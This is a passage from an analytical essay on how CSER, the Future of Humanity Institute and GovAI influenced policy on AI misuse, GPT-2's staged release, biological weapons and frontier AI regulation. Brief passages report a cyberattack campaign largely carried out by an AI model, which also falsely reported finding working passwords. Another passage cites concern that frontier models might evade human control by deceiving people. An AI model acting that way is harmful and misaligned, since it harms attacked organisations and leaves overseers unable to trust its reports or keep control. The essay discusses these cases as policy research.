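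The third change is in the typical character of attacks, which Brundage and colleagues expected to become more effective, more precisely targeted, harder to trace and more likely to exploit flaws in AI systems. For example, someone who sends an autonomous machine to do harm does not have to be present, so investigators have less evidence. Not having to face the victim may also make the attacker more willing to act.

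Defenders can use the same technology, which is the weak point in this reasoning. Brundage and colleagues accepted this and did not claim to know which side would gain more in the long run. They expected defence to succeed where a solution was visible, needed little new coordination and suited the interests of those who had to pay for it. Email providers, for instance, already protected their users with spam filters. Physical defences looked less promising, since equipment against drones is affordable at an airport but not on a crowded street. They thought it would be harder still to protect people from manipulation.

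The report makes four main recommendations, all very general. Policymakers should work closely with technical researchers. Researchers should consider misuse when they choose what to study, and warn others when they foresee harm. The field should borrow tested practices from areas such as computer security, including red teaming, in which experts attack a system to find its flaws. More kinds of people should join the discussion. Almost nobody could object to recommendations this general, but it is also hard to establish whether anyone followed them. The report lists its more specific ideas, including delays in publishing research, as questions for further study.

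### Why officials could use it

A civil servant could accept all of this without any opinion about extinction or future generations. The three domains resembled the work of existing cyber agencies, police forces and election authorities, and departments can plan five years ahead. Brundage and colleagues could also point to past events. The Islamic State had attacked from the air with cheap hobby drones, and automated accounts had tried to sway opinion during the American election of 2016. In late 2017, while the report was still being written, people began posting "deepfakes", videos in which software swaps one person's face for another's. The report therefore had data that officials recognise, which is the condition existential-risk researchers usually find hardest to meet.

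The University of Cambridge promoted the report in the same terms. Its *Global AI experts sound the alarm* quoted an expert who spoke of "superhuman hacking, surveillance, persuasion, and physical target identification". The centres' older worry appears only briefly, in the report's conclusion, where Brundage and colleagues imagine powerful systems that anyone could give dangerous goals.

Researchers who cared mainly about extinction still had good reason to write about fraud and drones. If AI developers learned to check for misuse while their systems were weak, they would have the habit when the systems became dangerous. But an official who relied on the report would learn to watch for malicious people and might overlook systems that cause harm without anyone intending it. CSER's evidence to the Lords in 2021 also left out this unintended harm.

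### The two official citations

The University of Cambridge identifies two citations of the 2018 report in official documents. The House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence cited it in footnote 9 of its own April 2018 report. The Public-Private Analytic Exchange Program, led by the US Department of Homeland Security and the Defense Intelligence Agency, cited it in footnote 3 of *AI: Using standards to mitigate risks*.

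Cambridge does not explain what either footnote supports. Their low numbers place them near the beginning, where authors usually introduce a subject, so they probably gave background rather than support for a recommendation. Brundage and colleagues are also unlikely to have influenced the Lords much, because the Lords committee had been at work since the previous summer and reported only two months after their paper was published. Kelly, in *Artificial Intelligence Ethics Crucial says House of Lords*, described the committee's main message as a call for ethical AI that would never have "autonomous power to hurt, destroy or deceive" people. That principle concerns what machines may do by themselves, whereas Brundage and colleagues had written about people misusing AI.

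The American citation is also weaker than Cambridge's summary suggests. The summary refers to reports from "US Government Departments", but the citing paper came from a joint programme with private companies and is not the policy of either department. Cambridge also mentions praise from a British minister, the commander of the Australian Defence College and a former president of the main association of AI researchers, but lists no document recording it.

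A series of workshops is probably better evidence of influence than a committee's footnote, because helping to run workshops takes more commitment. CSER organised the series with the Alan Turing Institute and the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory, a British government body, to study how machine learning was changing propaganda. The workshops covered "epistemic security", the term that CSER later used in its evidence to the Lords. However, only Cambridge's account attributes the series to the 2018 report.

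### The staged release of GPT-2

GPT-2 was a program that continued text by repeatedly predicting the next word. OpenAI had trained it on eight million web pages, and it could write several coherent paragraphs on a familiar subject about half the time. The full version had 1.5 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. Anyone who obtains these numbers, also called weights, can run and alter the model.

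AI researchers normally published their work in full, but on 14 February 2019 OpenAI announced in *Better language models and their implications* that it would withhold its full language model, along with the training code and data, and release only a much smaller version. It feared that people would use the model to produce "deceptive, biased, or abusive language at scale", such as false news stories, spam and messages that impersonated others. OpenAI called the decision an experiment, admitted that it might be wrong, and promised only to discuss the matter again in six months.

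In May the company began what it called a staged release. MIT Technology Review described this as a revision of the company's earlier stance, so the delay that later became a model for others was partly improvised. Synced's *OpenAI Releases 1.5 Billion Parameter GPT-2 Model* (2019) dates the release of the full version to 5 November.

| Date in 2019 | Parameters | What OpenAI said about the decision |
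|---|---|---|
| 14 February | 124 million | The full model could help people deceive or abuse others on a large scale |
| May | 355 million | Many others could already train a similar system, and the risk was well below that of the full model |
| August | 774 million | More than five groups had told the company that they had replicated GPT-2 |
| 5 November | 1.5 billion | There was no strong evidence of misuse, and others had released larger models |

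OpenAI intended the time between stages for research. Its review, *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (2019), describes the work done by the company and its partners. Researchers at Cornell University showed people articles by GPT-2 and found that 72 per cent of one group judged them credible, compared with 83 per cent for real articles from the *New York Times*. A terrorism research centre at the Middlebury Institute retrained the model to produce propaganda for four extreme ideologies. OpenAI also built a detector that caught about 95 per cent of the full model's output.

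A detector that catches 95 per cent of machine-written articles can still flag more human articles than machine ones. Suppose that one article in a hundred is machine-written, and that the detector also wrongly flags 5 per cent of human writing. Among 10,000 articles, it would correctly flag 95 and wrongly flag 495, so about five out of six flags would be false. The OpenAI team thought that a usable detector would need an accuracy of at least 99.9 per cent.

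Many researchers objected to the delay. Anima Anandkumar, then head of machine-learning research at the chip company Nvidia, accused OpenAI on Twitter of spreading hype and fear and of preventing others from reproducing its work. Outside scientists need to examine a model to confirm results or design defences against it. *Some thoughts on zero-day threats in AI, and OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019), which appeared the day after the announcement, repeated the recommendations of Brundage and colleagues and set out a case for releasing the model, because that side had received little careful attention. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* defended the company, arguing that fake material had never been so easy to produce and that people had never depended so much on social media for the truth.

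The critics were right that the delay could not keep the technology from a capable group for long, as OpenAI had acknowledged in February. No misuse was known by November, but this does not settle the argument, because the caution may have worked or the model may never have been very dangerous. OpenAI also said it could not be aware of every threat. The strongest argument for the experiment is that it had only minor drawbacks. Researchers waited nine months for the full model and in the meantime learned something about how convincing such text was.

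The comparison with computer security has a more basic problem. OpenAI called its decision an experiment in "responsible disclosure", the practice of reporting a software flaw privately so that the manufacturer can repair it before criminals hear of it. The delay can end once the flaw is repaired. A model that writes convincing lies has no single flaw to repair. Waiting gives the public and the makers of detectors time to prepare, but nobody can say when they are ready.

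### Whose recommendation was it?

According to the University of Cambridge, OpenAI delayed publication "in accordance with the CSER recommendation". The report did come out a year before OpenAI's announcement, but delayed publication was not among its four recommendations. Brundage and colleagues asked whether it might be right to withhold or delay some findings, and wrote that they wanted to encourage discussion "rather than propose a specific solution". In their closing analysis they did urge people to experiment with new kinds of openness where appropriate, and OpenAI's decision matches that advice. "In accordance with" is therefore fair as a loose description, but "recommendation" is too strong a word for a cautious suggestion.

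OpenAI's announcement does not name the report. It cites the company's 2018 charter, in which OpenAI predicted that safety and security concerns would lead it to publish less. It also refers to debates about responsible publication in biotechnology and cybersecurity, the two fields that Brundage and colleagues had suggested as models. The announcement closely resembles the report because the same people helped write both. Dario Amodei and Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when they helped write the 2018 report, and Brundage had since moved there from Oxford. All three were among the seven people who wrote the GPT-2 announcement. Allan Dafoe and Rebecca Crootof, who had also helped write the report, commented on drafts of the announcement.

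This makes it very likely that the report's ideas affected the decision, but much less likely that CSER persuaded OpenAI. OpenAI had sent staff to the workshop and helped to write the report, so it was partly following its own advice. No one from CSER helped to write the announcement. CSER's researchers can claim some credit for the workshop and for Avin's work as joint lead author, but the Oxford institute has a stronger claim because its lead author went to work for OpenAI. Cambridge acknowledges Oxford as a partner in the report but attributes the contested idea to CSER.

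The supporting evidence comes from a manager at the Partnership on AI, a non-profit coalition of companies, universities and charities. The manager could speak with authority about the debate that followed, but took no part in OpenAI's decision. A statement from Brundage, Clark or Amodei about which arguments influenced that decision would be far better evidence.

### From one company to a norm

OpenAI wanted its experiment to influence other developers, and for a time it did. In August 2019, OpenAI reported that the company Hugging Face and a team from the Allen Institute for AI and the University of Washington had explicitly adopted similar staged releases. AI21 Labs, an Israeli start-up, published only a small version of its text generator. But Nvidia trained a version of GPT-2 more than five times as large as the original, and by November other groups had released bigger models than OpenAI's.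 Researchers at Cambridge and the Thoughtful Technology Project also wrote a paper in the summer of 2019 on how to release research on synthetic media.

The Partnership on AI tried to draw general guidance from this episode. It hosted a dinner with OpenAI on the subject in early 2019, and by June the two had begun a joint project on publication norms. CSER researchers also worked with the Partnership on this. The guidance, *Managing the Risks of AI Research*, came out in May 2021. It recommended that researchers describe the possible harms of their work in their papers, that research leaders review those harms early in a project, and that conferences and journals consider them when judging submissions.

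This proposal is milder than OpenAI's experiment. It is mainly meant to make researchers think and write about consequences, which they can do while still publishing everything. It also came out after the deadline for the research assessment in which Cambridge claimed that CSER had changed international norms on publication. By then there was a real debate, and some developers had changed their practice, but "norm" suggests a shared expectation that most of the field did not yet have.

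*On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* (2021) identified a problem that the Partnership's guidance did not solve. In a staged release, the developer chooses who may examine the model first, and those people may hesitate to publish embarrassing findings for fear of losing access. The paper proposed that a neutral board choose them instead. Unlike OpenAI's arrangement, this would have taken power away from the developer.

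A staged release also depends on keeping the model's weights secure. In 2022 the British company Stability AI offered its image generator, Stable Diffusion, through a hosted service before releasing the weights. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) reports that someone leaked them after 12 days, and notes that serious research on a model's social effects takes at least weeks and sometimes years.

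### The forecasts and restricted release today

In 2018, Brundage and colleagues knew of no publicly documented attack that used AI, apart from experiments by security researchers. They expected criminals and governments to start using it soon. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that a group it believed to be backed by the Chinese state had used its Claude model to attack about thirty organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. Anthropic estimated that the model had done 80 to 90 per cent of the work, with people stepping in for a few important decisions. The model also made mistakes, such as reporting that it had found passwords that did not work.

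This supports the forecast that automation would let a small team attack many targets, though it came after the five years the forecast covered. It is not fully independent confirmation, because Anthropic's founders include Amodei and Clark, who had helped make the forecast. Security researchers also complained that the company had published too few technical details for others to check its account.

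The forecast about imitated voices has also held up. In July 2025 the US State Department warned its diplomats that an impostor had used AI to copy the voice and writing style of Secretary of State Marco Rubio. The impostor had contacted three foreign ministers, a state governor and a member of Congress. American officials did not know who was responsible, consistent with the prediction that such attacks would be hard to trace.

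Anthropic, by contrast, could say who it thought was behind the attacks it reported, because the attackers had used a model that ran on the company's service and left records there. In 2018 Brundage and colleagues had discussed this kind of arrangement, which they called central access, where customers use a capability through a provider without holding the technology themselves. They asked whether it could limit misuse without preventing ordinary use.

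Most leading developers, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, now keep the weights of their strongest models private and sell access through hosted services. This lets them refuse certain requests, look for signs of abuse, close accounts and reserve some capabilities for vetted customers. It also protects their business, and Brundage and colleagues had warned that companies might use fears of misuse as an excuse for commercially motivated secrecy. Outsiders can seldom tell whether a company is withholding weights to prevent misuse or to protect its business, since both motives lead to the same decision.

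Other developers publish their weights, and nobody can recall a model once people have downloaded it. In August 2025, OpenAI released its first open-weight language models since GPT-2. Before the release, its researchers retrained the larger model to be as dangerous as possible in biology and hacking, to see what a malicious user might achieve. They judged that it stayed below the company's threshold for high risk. This test resembles the pre-publication risk assessment that Brundage and colleagues had asked others to consider. But OpenAI itself ran the test, set the threshold and made the decision, without a neutral board of the kind proposed in 2021.

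## Biological weapons and biotechnology

CSER and the Future of Humanity Institute entered an established debate about biological weapons. States had banned the weapons in 1972, a small United Nations office served the treaty, and specialists had followed its meetings for decades. By contrast, few governments had rules on AI or officials in charge of it when the centres started writing about AI policy. On biological weapons, the centres contributed methods for collecting expert judgement and an interest in the worst outbreaks, but most of the policy proposals they supported were older than the centres.

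### What the Biological Weapons Convention bans

The Biological Weapons Convention was the first treaty to ban an entire class of weapons of mass destruction worldwide, according to *The Ninth BWC Review Conference* (2022), a bulletin from BWPP, a network of campaign groups. It took effect in 1975. Its members promise never to develop, produce, stockpile or acquire germs or toxins in types or quantities that have no peaceful justification. The ban depends on purpose, so a laboratory may grow a dangerous germ to test a vaccine but not to make a weapon.

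This wording lets the treaty cover techniques that nobody had thought of in 1972. At their 2016 review conference, the members agreed that the treaty applies to every scientific development without a peaceful purpose, according to a British minister's statement reproduced in Parallel Parliament's *Tuesday 10th January 2017* (2017). But the wording also makes cheating hard to detect, since a vaccine factory and a weapons factory can use much of the same equipment.

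The Convention has no inspectors, and the Soviet Union showed the danger of this by running a huge secret weapons programme after it joined. The treaty on chemical weapons has an inspectorate, the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons, but talks on a similar system for biological weapons collapsed in 2001. Members exchange yearly declarations about their laboratories and other relevant activities, but nobody verifies these declarations. In a joint statement reprinted in The Trench's *BTWC Meeting 2017* (2017), campaigners and academics complained that "suspicions fester, unresolved". They also said that 82 members were behind with their payments and that the treaty's support unit had three staff but needed five.

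Science changes faster than this system does. The members hold a full review only every five years and decide by consensus, so one government can block a change that all the others want. The gene-editing method CRISPR was first demonstrated in 2012 and had spread to laboratories around the world before the next review in 2016. In 2011 the members had agreed to discuss science every year, but workshop participants noted that these discussions would not necessarily lead to recommendations, according to the Virtual Biosecurity Center's summary, *Deconstructing the Final Document of the BWC Seventh Review Conference*.

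### CSER's workshop and the meeting in Geneva

The 2016 conference ended without agreement on a programme of work for the next five years, according to BWPP's *The 2017 Meeting of States Parties* (2017). The members decided to try again in Geneva in December 2017. Earlier that year, CSER held a workshop on what to do next, led by Catherine Rhodes of CSER and Malcolm Dando, a biological-weapons specialist at the University of Bradford.

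According to Rios Rojas and colleagues, the centre's researchers identified weaknesses in the negotiations, asked an expert on the Convention what could realistically be achieved, and talked to the people involved about what they expected. At the workshop, each participant spoke for five minutes under the Chatham House Rule, which had also applied at the Oxford workshop on AI.

CSER's *Workshop Report Series* describes three possible results in Geneva that the participants planned for. States might agree on a more effective programme, which campaigners could support with expertise and help for small delegations. They might agree on more of the same, and campaigners would probably look for other routes to influence. Or they might settle nothing of substance until 2021, and campaigners would turn to training and national policy. Early in the workshop it became clear that one of the two weaker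 outcomes was highly likely, so the group spent more time on the longer term.

CSER wrote three versions of its report: one for readers who knew the Biological Weapons Convention, one with background for other readers, and a summary. It then submitted the report to the Convention's UN office for circulation and used it as the basis for articles.

The Future of Humanity Institute and CSER also held a joint lunchtime session in Geneva on 6 December, on "global catastrophic biological risk". It was one of 17 side events that week listed in the programme published by UNODA, the UN's disarmament office. The centres did not soften the term for this audience, perhaps because people who work on biological weapons are used to thinking about mass death.

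A draft of the BWC's *Report of the Meeting of States Parties* (2017) does not mention CSER or its workshop. It records that 33 non-governmental organisations and research institutes attended and that some spoke in an informal session, but it does not name the other 32 either, so the omission does not show that delegates ignored the centre. The meeting drew on working papers from member states and on statements from states, international organisations and the support unit. CSER's report clearly lacked the standing of a government paper, and delegates could use its arguments without citing it.

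States agreed to hold twelve days of meetings a year, including two days of expert discussion on science. The campaigners' joint statement had gone further, calling for open-ended working groups, including one on science that could recommend action. The states kept the older format, in which experts write factual reports and reach conclusions only by consensus. BWPP's *The Conclusion of the MSP, an Agreed Work Programme and Some Reflections* (2017) noted signs of a compromise in the wording. CSER's workshop had predicted the outcome fairly well, but there is no evidence that the workshop affected it.

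The centre also did not originate the call for regular scientific review. The InterAcademy Partnership, a network of science academies, describes a roundtable in April 2016 at which technical experts, advisers and other interested parties from 13 countries discussed how to organise such a review. Rhodes and Dando had published options for a scientific advisory panel in 2007, five years before CSER existed. Nobody listed under CSER at the time helped to draft the joint statement, although Rhodes and her colleague Lalitha Sundaram endorsed it as individuals. The centres gained expertise in this field by recruiting from the older community. Piers Millett, one of the statement's seven drafters, had worked in the Convention's support unit before he joined the Oxford institute.

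At the next review, in 2022, the members decided to work towards a permanent mechanism for scientific advice (BWC Working Group, *Draft final report of the Working Group*, 2025). CBW Events, a specialist reporting service, called the text on this point sparse and said it was what remained after negotiators removed other material. In April 2023, CSER brought together 19 experts, including some from the British government, to discuss the consequences (CSER, *Ninth Review Conference of the Biological Weapons Convention*, 2023). The working group that was to recommend a mechanism was due to hold its ninth session in August 2026, and CBW Events (2026) still listed science and verification among the group's seven topics.

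### How a horizon scan works

A horizon scan is an organised search for developments that may soon matter. In its policy brief, CSER argues that governments usually collect scientific advice in an unstructured way that is open to bias. For instance, officials may call experts they already know, or a committee may defer to its most senior member. The centre's scans of biological engineering use the IDEA procedure ("investigate, discuss, estimate and aggregate").

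In their 2017 scan, *A transatlantic perspective on 20 emerging issues in biological engineering*, Bonnie Wintle and colleagues reduced 70 possible issues to 20. Luke Kemp and others repeated the exercise with 38 participants for *Bioengineering horizon scan 2020*. They asked for novel, plausible and high-impact issues and received 83. The participants scored the issues and stated whether they had heard of each one before, then discussed them and scored them again to produce a final list of 20.

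Scoring twice lets people change their minds after hearing an argument, while still giving a confident speaker only one vote. Suppose that twelve people rate an issue out of 100. The two who know the subject give it 90 and the other ten give it 20, so the average is about 32 and the issue seems likely to be dropped. In the discussion, the two specialists explain what the others have missed. If the ten then raise their scores to 60, the average rises to 65. If the ten instead point out an obstacle that the specialists had overlooked, the average may fall.

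The procedure cannot correct for a poor choice of participants. The 2020 list differed substantially from the 2017 list, which 27 people in Britain and the United States had produced. In *Bioengineering Horizon Scan 2020*, the reprinted version, Kemp and his co-authors suggest four causes: a more diverse group, better methods, a broader definition of the field, and changes in the research itself. These changes happened together, so nobody can tell how much of the difference came from new science and how much from new participants. Because scans favour novelty, they may also leave out a serious danger that everyone already knows about.

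The 2017 list included "platform technologies", which manufacturers can adapt from one disease to another. That item looks prescient, since many of the COVID-19 vaccine candidates came from platforms built for diseases such as influenza and Ebola, as the 2020 team noted in a text that The Wire Science reprinted. A fair test of the list's foresight would cover all twenty items, including those that came to nothing. Wintle and colleagues did not suggest that applications of gene editing had developed because an earlier scan had mentioned them.

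CSER reports that its researchers presented the 2017 scan at the Geneva meeting and, the next year, to the scientific advisers of the chemical weapons organisation. It also reports high praise from academics and governance specialists, but mentions no decision that either body took as a result.

### The foresight system for the World Health Organization

CSER's work with the World Health Organization (WHO) went further, because it helped the agency to run such exercises itself. According to Rios Rojas and colleagues, the researchers reviewed the literature on foresight methods and identified the relevant parts of the WHO and the people whose judgement they should collect. They designed a system with the agency through repeated workshops and interviews, then coached staff through using it for the first time.

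The project led to two publications, one on emerging technologies that people could use for good or harm and one on trends in global public health. CSER shared authorship with the WHO partly to win support inside the agency. This probably helped, since officials have more reason to defend a report that carries their names. Shared authorship also makes the publications less useful as independent evidence of the centre's influence.

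Still, this is a stronger case than the Geneva workshop. CSER could work with one organisation that wanted the service, whereas its proposals at the Convention needed every member state to agree. However, CSER is the only source for this account, and it does not say whether the WHO kept using the system or changed a budget, a warning or a guideline because of it.

### A survey of 272 experts on AI

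Researchers outside the centres use similar methods for AI. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a Delphi study led from MIT and the University of Queensland. In a Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously over several rounds and see a summary of the group's answers and reasons before each new round. The study ran from September to November 2025, and 214 of the 272 participants completed all three rounds. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, CSER's founding executive director, is one of the paper's many co-authors, but the Delphi method is decades older than CSER, and his co-authorship does not make the study the centre's achievement.

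| | Horizon scan, 2017 | Horizon scan, 2020 | Delphi study, 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experts | 27 from two countries | 38 from 13 countries | 272 from 37 countries |
| Starting list | 70 issues | 83 issues | 24 risks from an existing classification |
| Main question | What is emerging, important and little known? | What is novel, plausible and high-impact? | How likely is each level of harm by 2030? |
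| Result | 20 issues | 20 issues | Probabilities for each risk |

For each risk they knew about, participants divided 100 points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic. They did this twice, first assuming that governments and companies would carry on as they were, then assuming that both would take practical, cost-effective precautions. Under the first assumption, the average probability of catastrophe within five years was at least 10 per cent for 18 of the 24 risks. For weapons and cyberattacks it was 21 per cent, which fell to 12 per cent with precautions. That category combined hacking with biological, chemical and other weapons, so the study has no separate figure for biological weapons.

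These numbers depend on a broad definition. Saeri and colleagues counted an outcome as catastrophic if, for example, it killed more than a million people or cost more than $100 billion. Hurricane Katrina would meet the cost threshold, though few people would call it a global catastrophe. In its evidence to the Lords, CSER had put the lower threshold at ten million deaths. Forecasting tournaments with much stricter definitions, in one case 800 million deaths, produced estimates between 0.01 and 0.35 per cent by 2030.

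Averages can also mislead. If nine experts put the chance of a catastrophe at 1 per cent and the tenth puts it at 91 per cent, the average is 10 per cent, which none of them believes. This matters here because the participants disagreed most about the catastrophic end of the scale. They were specialists in AI risk rather than people with a record of accurate forecasts, and some had nominated themselves. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge these limits and describe the figures as summaries of belief.

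The study is probably more reliable on who should act. Participants largely agreed that the public and users of AI were the most exposed, and that responsibility lay mainly with governments, regulators and the developers of general-purpose systems. Officials may find the percentages more useful than a list of emerging issues because the percentages look like the scores in a national risk assessment, but this similarity could also lead officials to trust them too much.

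Events may prompt officials to act faster than any survey does. TechTarget, a trade publisher, compared the study's findings with recent American policy and pointed to an executive order on early government access to advanced AI models, issued after reports of one model's hacking abilities. It argued that governments act quickly on dangers that fit existing security work and more slowly on others, such as job losses or the concentration of power.

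### Britain's Biological Security Strategy

Britain published a Biological Security Strategy in July 2018 and a new one in June 2023. Researchers from both centres tried to influence policy between the two. In September 2019 Cassidy Nelson and colleagues (2019) from the Oxford institute sent evidence to the parliamentary committee on national security. They had held a four-hour workshop whose participants examined eight topics in detail and endorsed four recommendations. Nelson later led work on biosecurity at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, the London think tank.

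When the Cabinet Office asked for evidence for the new strategy, CSER replied jointly with BioRISC, a biosecurity group at a Cambridge college. Their *Submission of Evidence to The Cabinet Office Enquiry* called for a body that could lead on international initiatives and work more closely with industry. It also recommended that the government monitor science more systematically and involve academics and civil society.

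CSER also had personal access to government. Rios Rojas and colleagues write that the Cabinet Office invited the centre to submit proposals after it had used its contacts, and that organisations such as the Centre for Long-Term Resilience trained the researchers in the process. The researchers followed scripts in the meetings to avoid missing a point. Rios Rojas and colleagues do not specify which policy the researchers discussed.

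The 2023 strategy promised a Biosecurity Leadership Council with members from industry and universities, and a "Biothreats Radar" to bring together information on threats. Both resemble what CSER and BioRISC had requested. But the resemblance is weak evidence of the centres' influence, because after COVID-19 almost anyone advising the government would have asked for better monitoring and closer links with industry. The centres may have contributed more through people such as Nelson, though their part in policy, like that of the Oxford institute's other alumni, is hard for outsiders to see.

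In October 2024 the British government published guidance asking companies that make DNA to order to check both the order and the customer. Toby Ord had argued in *The Precipice* that all DNA synthesis should be screened, by international regulation if the industry could not manage it alone. But Britain could have taken the basic idea from elsewhere, since several companies had agreed on common screening rules in 2009 and the US government issued guidance the next year. Ord's proposal was distinctive in covering every order, which the voluntary British guidance did not guarantee. The Tony Blair Institute's *A New National Purpose* later urged ministers to introduce "robust safeguards around DNA synthesis", which suggests that the institute did not think the matter settled.

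### What scientists can do themselves

Sundaram (2023), in *Existential Risk and Science Governance*, argues that researchers on existential risk think too much about control from above and too little about how scientists behave. One of her examples is a 2019 paper by Bostrom, who compared inventions to balls drawn from an urn. He suggested that humanity may eventually draw a black ball, a technology that by default destroys the civilisation that invents it. He saw few ways to prevent this without much stronger surveillance and global government, though he conceded that these might not be desirable overall.

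Sundaram objects to treating science as something the state must either police or leave alone. Training, funding, professional codes and laboratory habits also affect which experiments people do and how carefully they do them. They can have this effect before regulators know enough about a technology to write good rules for it.

The best-known case of scientific self-governance began in the 1970s, when biologists learned to combine DNA from different organisms. Some of them asked their colleagues to postpone certain experiments, although nobody had been harmed, and as far as anyone knows, the others complied. In 1975 about 150 molecular biologists met at Asilomar in California and agreed to match safety measures to the estimated risk of each experiment. Their recommendations became the basis for much of the American regulation that followed.

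Sundaram also notes that only one bioethicist attended and that the agenda left out biological warfare, in the same year that the Convention took effect. She asks whether the scientists were trying to forestall stricter rules. Even if they were, the safety measures may have been good, but a group that regulates itself can also choose which questions not to discuss.

Sundaram studies community laboratories, where people practise biology outside universities and companies. Some writers on existential risk worry that a lone amateur might create something dangerous there. Sundaram found that many of these laboratories interview new members, encourage people to work in pairs and require them to accept a code of ethics. Members have a strong incentive to be careful, since one accident could ruin the reputation of them all. In 2020 several laboratory leaders and safety experts published a shared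 safety handbook.

This is good evidence that the hobby is not lawless, but it comes mostly from people willing to join a group and talk to a researcher. Someone who works alone or wants to do harm can avoid interviews and ignore codes of conduct. Self-governance therefore protects better against carelessness than against malice. To guard against malice, states still need laws, intelligence and some way to check on one another.

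Sundaram wants universities to teach future scientists about existential risk and professional bodies to take more responsibility for global dangers. She also suggests that the Convention's office invite institutions to nominate a wider range of working scientists for its expert meetings. The same specialists tend to attend these meetings each year. The change would cost little, but the support unit that would have to organise it was short of staff in 2017.

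She recognises several limits. A doctoral student who objects to an experiment may depend on the supervisor who designed it. Universities accept money from the arms industry, which gives them a reason to avoid awkward questions about weapons. A government can demand particular research whatever the scientists think. The Soviet programme employed thousands of people on weapons that their country had promised not to make, and a code of ethics would have given little protection to anyone who refused.

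## GovAI and the rules for the largest AI models

Researchers at the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI) doubted that developers of the most capable AI models could govern themselves. In July 2023 they and co-authors from universities, think tanks and AI companies proposed safety standards for such models, reports to the government, and an authority to enforce the standards. They suggested using training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train a model, to decide which models to cover. The United States, the European Union, California and New York have since used compute this way, though the American federal rule lasted less than 15 months.

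### From Yale to London

GovAI grew out of a research group on the global politics of AI that started at Yale in 2016 and an Oxford programme that began the next year. Allan Dafoe founded the centre inside the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018.

In 2021 Dafoe had the chance to take a senior post at DeepMind, Google's AI company. Oxford would not let him hold both jobs, and GovAI's place in the university depended on his post there, so the centre's staff decided to leave Oxford and set up a non-profit. They had already considered this, partly to escape the university's bureaucracy and partly because most members of their network worked elsewhere.

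One reader of the announcement objected that an organisation co-led by a DeepMind employee would find it hard to study the regulation of AI companies impartially. GovAI replied that people with a clear conflict of interest would withdraw from the relevant decisions, and that neither industry, government nor academia would have a majority on its board. When GovAI relaunched, Ben Garfinkel, a former member of the Yale group, was acting director, and Dafoe became president, an advisory role. GovAI also published a conflict-of-interest policy and said it did not accept money from private companies.

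### Staff, money and alumni

GovAI's *Annual Report 2025* (2026) describes rapid growth. GovAI moved its British office from Oxford to London, and its full-time staff rose from about 30 to 40. Expenses almost doubled to $11.9 million, about 60 per cent of it for staff. The main donors were Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), the Survival and Flourishing Fund and Longview Philanthropy, all of which support other groups in the field. For comparison, the EA Forum's *Centre for the Governance of AI* puts Open Philanthropy's total support up to July 2022 at nearly $3 million.

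GovAI's researchers now study much more than regulation. Some helped run a randomised trial of AI tools in legal work, which found productivity gains of 34 to 140 per cent on most of the tasks. Amelia Michael found that a large data centre has a similar total cost in the United States and the United Arab Emirates, which suggests that American companies build in the Emirates for other reasons, such as subsidies or delays at home.

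GovAI also trains people through three-month fellowships, which drew 18,000 applications in 2025. The director's introduction to the annual report gives the number of fellows as 74, but the chapter on training gives 81, which fits better with the growth rates in that chapter. Former fellows and visiting scholars took posts at the UK's AI Security Institute, the US Senate, Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Microsoft and several think tanks. GovAI also seconded staff to Britain's technology ministry and to the OECD, which advises its mostly rich member countries on policy.

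About 60 per cent of fellows have a longer-term job in AI governance a year after they finish. This is a good result for a training scheme, but GovAI has more than 200 applicants for each place and can choose people who might have found such jobs anyway. As with the Oxford institute's alumni, most fellows are hard to connect with particular decisions.

Jade Leung, a GovAI affiliate when it relaunched, helped lead the work on the 2023 proposal while at OpenAI. By November 2025 she was the British prime minister's adviser on AI and chief technology officer of the AI Security Institute. Markus Anderljung, GovAI's director of policy and research, worked on secondment at the Cabinet Office and later helped draft European rules.

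### Standards, reports and enforcement

*Frontier AI Regulation* (Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023) applied the term "frontier AI" to highly capable general-purpose models that could threaten public safety. Such a model might evade human control by deceiving people, carry out devastating cyberattacks, or help an untrained person make a biological weapon. CSER's evidence to the Lords and the 2018 report on malicious uses had largely left out the danger of a model evading human control. *Frontier AI Regulation* presented this danger to officials as a matter of public safety, which every government already accepts as its responsibility.

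They gave three reasons why ordinary regulation would struggle:

- A model may have dangerous capabilities that its developer neither intended nor noticed.
- Once many people can use a model, nobody can reliably prevent all misuse.
- Models spread quickly, so safeguards on the original may not matter for long.

Meta's LLaMA showed how quickly AI models can spread. In February 2023, Meta let researchers apply for access to the model's weights, and within a week people had posted them on several websites. The next month, a Stanford team spent less than $600 adapting LLaMA to imitate ChatGPT, although later research found the imitation weaker than the original.

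If these three problems are real, a law that applies only when a hospital or a bank uses a model comes too late. Anderljung and colleagues wanted rules to apply while a company was still developing the model. They proposed that governments bring together researchers, companies and civil society to write safety standards, which could later become binding. At a minimum, a developer would assess a model's dangers, let outside experts examine it, restrict its release according to the risk, and keep checking it afterwards. They suggested repeating a lighter version of the assessment about every three months, because users often find abilities that the developer missed.

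Regulators would also need information, which they could get by requiring companies to report on their models, sending in auditors, and protecting employees who disclose dangers. The paper's options for enforcement range from voluntary certificates to an authority that can impose fines. The strictest is to require a licence to release a frontier model widely, and perhaps even to develop one. Governments already license airlines, drug makers and banks, but Anderljung and colleagues thought licensing was justified only for the riskiest activities, where weaker measures seemed inadequate.

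*International Institutions for Advanced AI* (Ho, Barnhart and colleagues, 2023), published the same month, extended the idea to international institutions. It proposed a body that would set global safety standards, help countries apply them, and possibly monitor compliance. Dafoe, by then at DeepMind, and Robert Trager of GovAI were among the co-authors, who acknowledged that such a body might not keep up with the technology and that states might have little reason to join. Governments have not created a body with such powers.

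### Why a regulator would count operations

Regulators have to decide which models a rule covers before anyone knows what those models can do or can measure how dangerous they are. In the GovAI paper *Training Compute Thresholds*, Heim and Koessler (2024) argued that training compute was the best available substitute for measuring danger directly.

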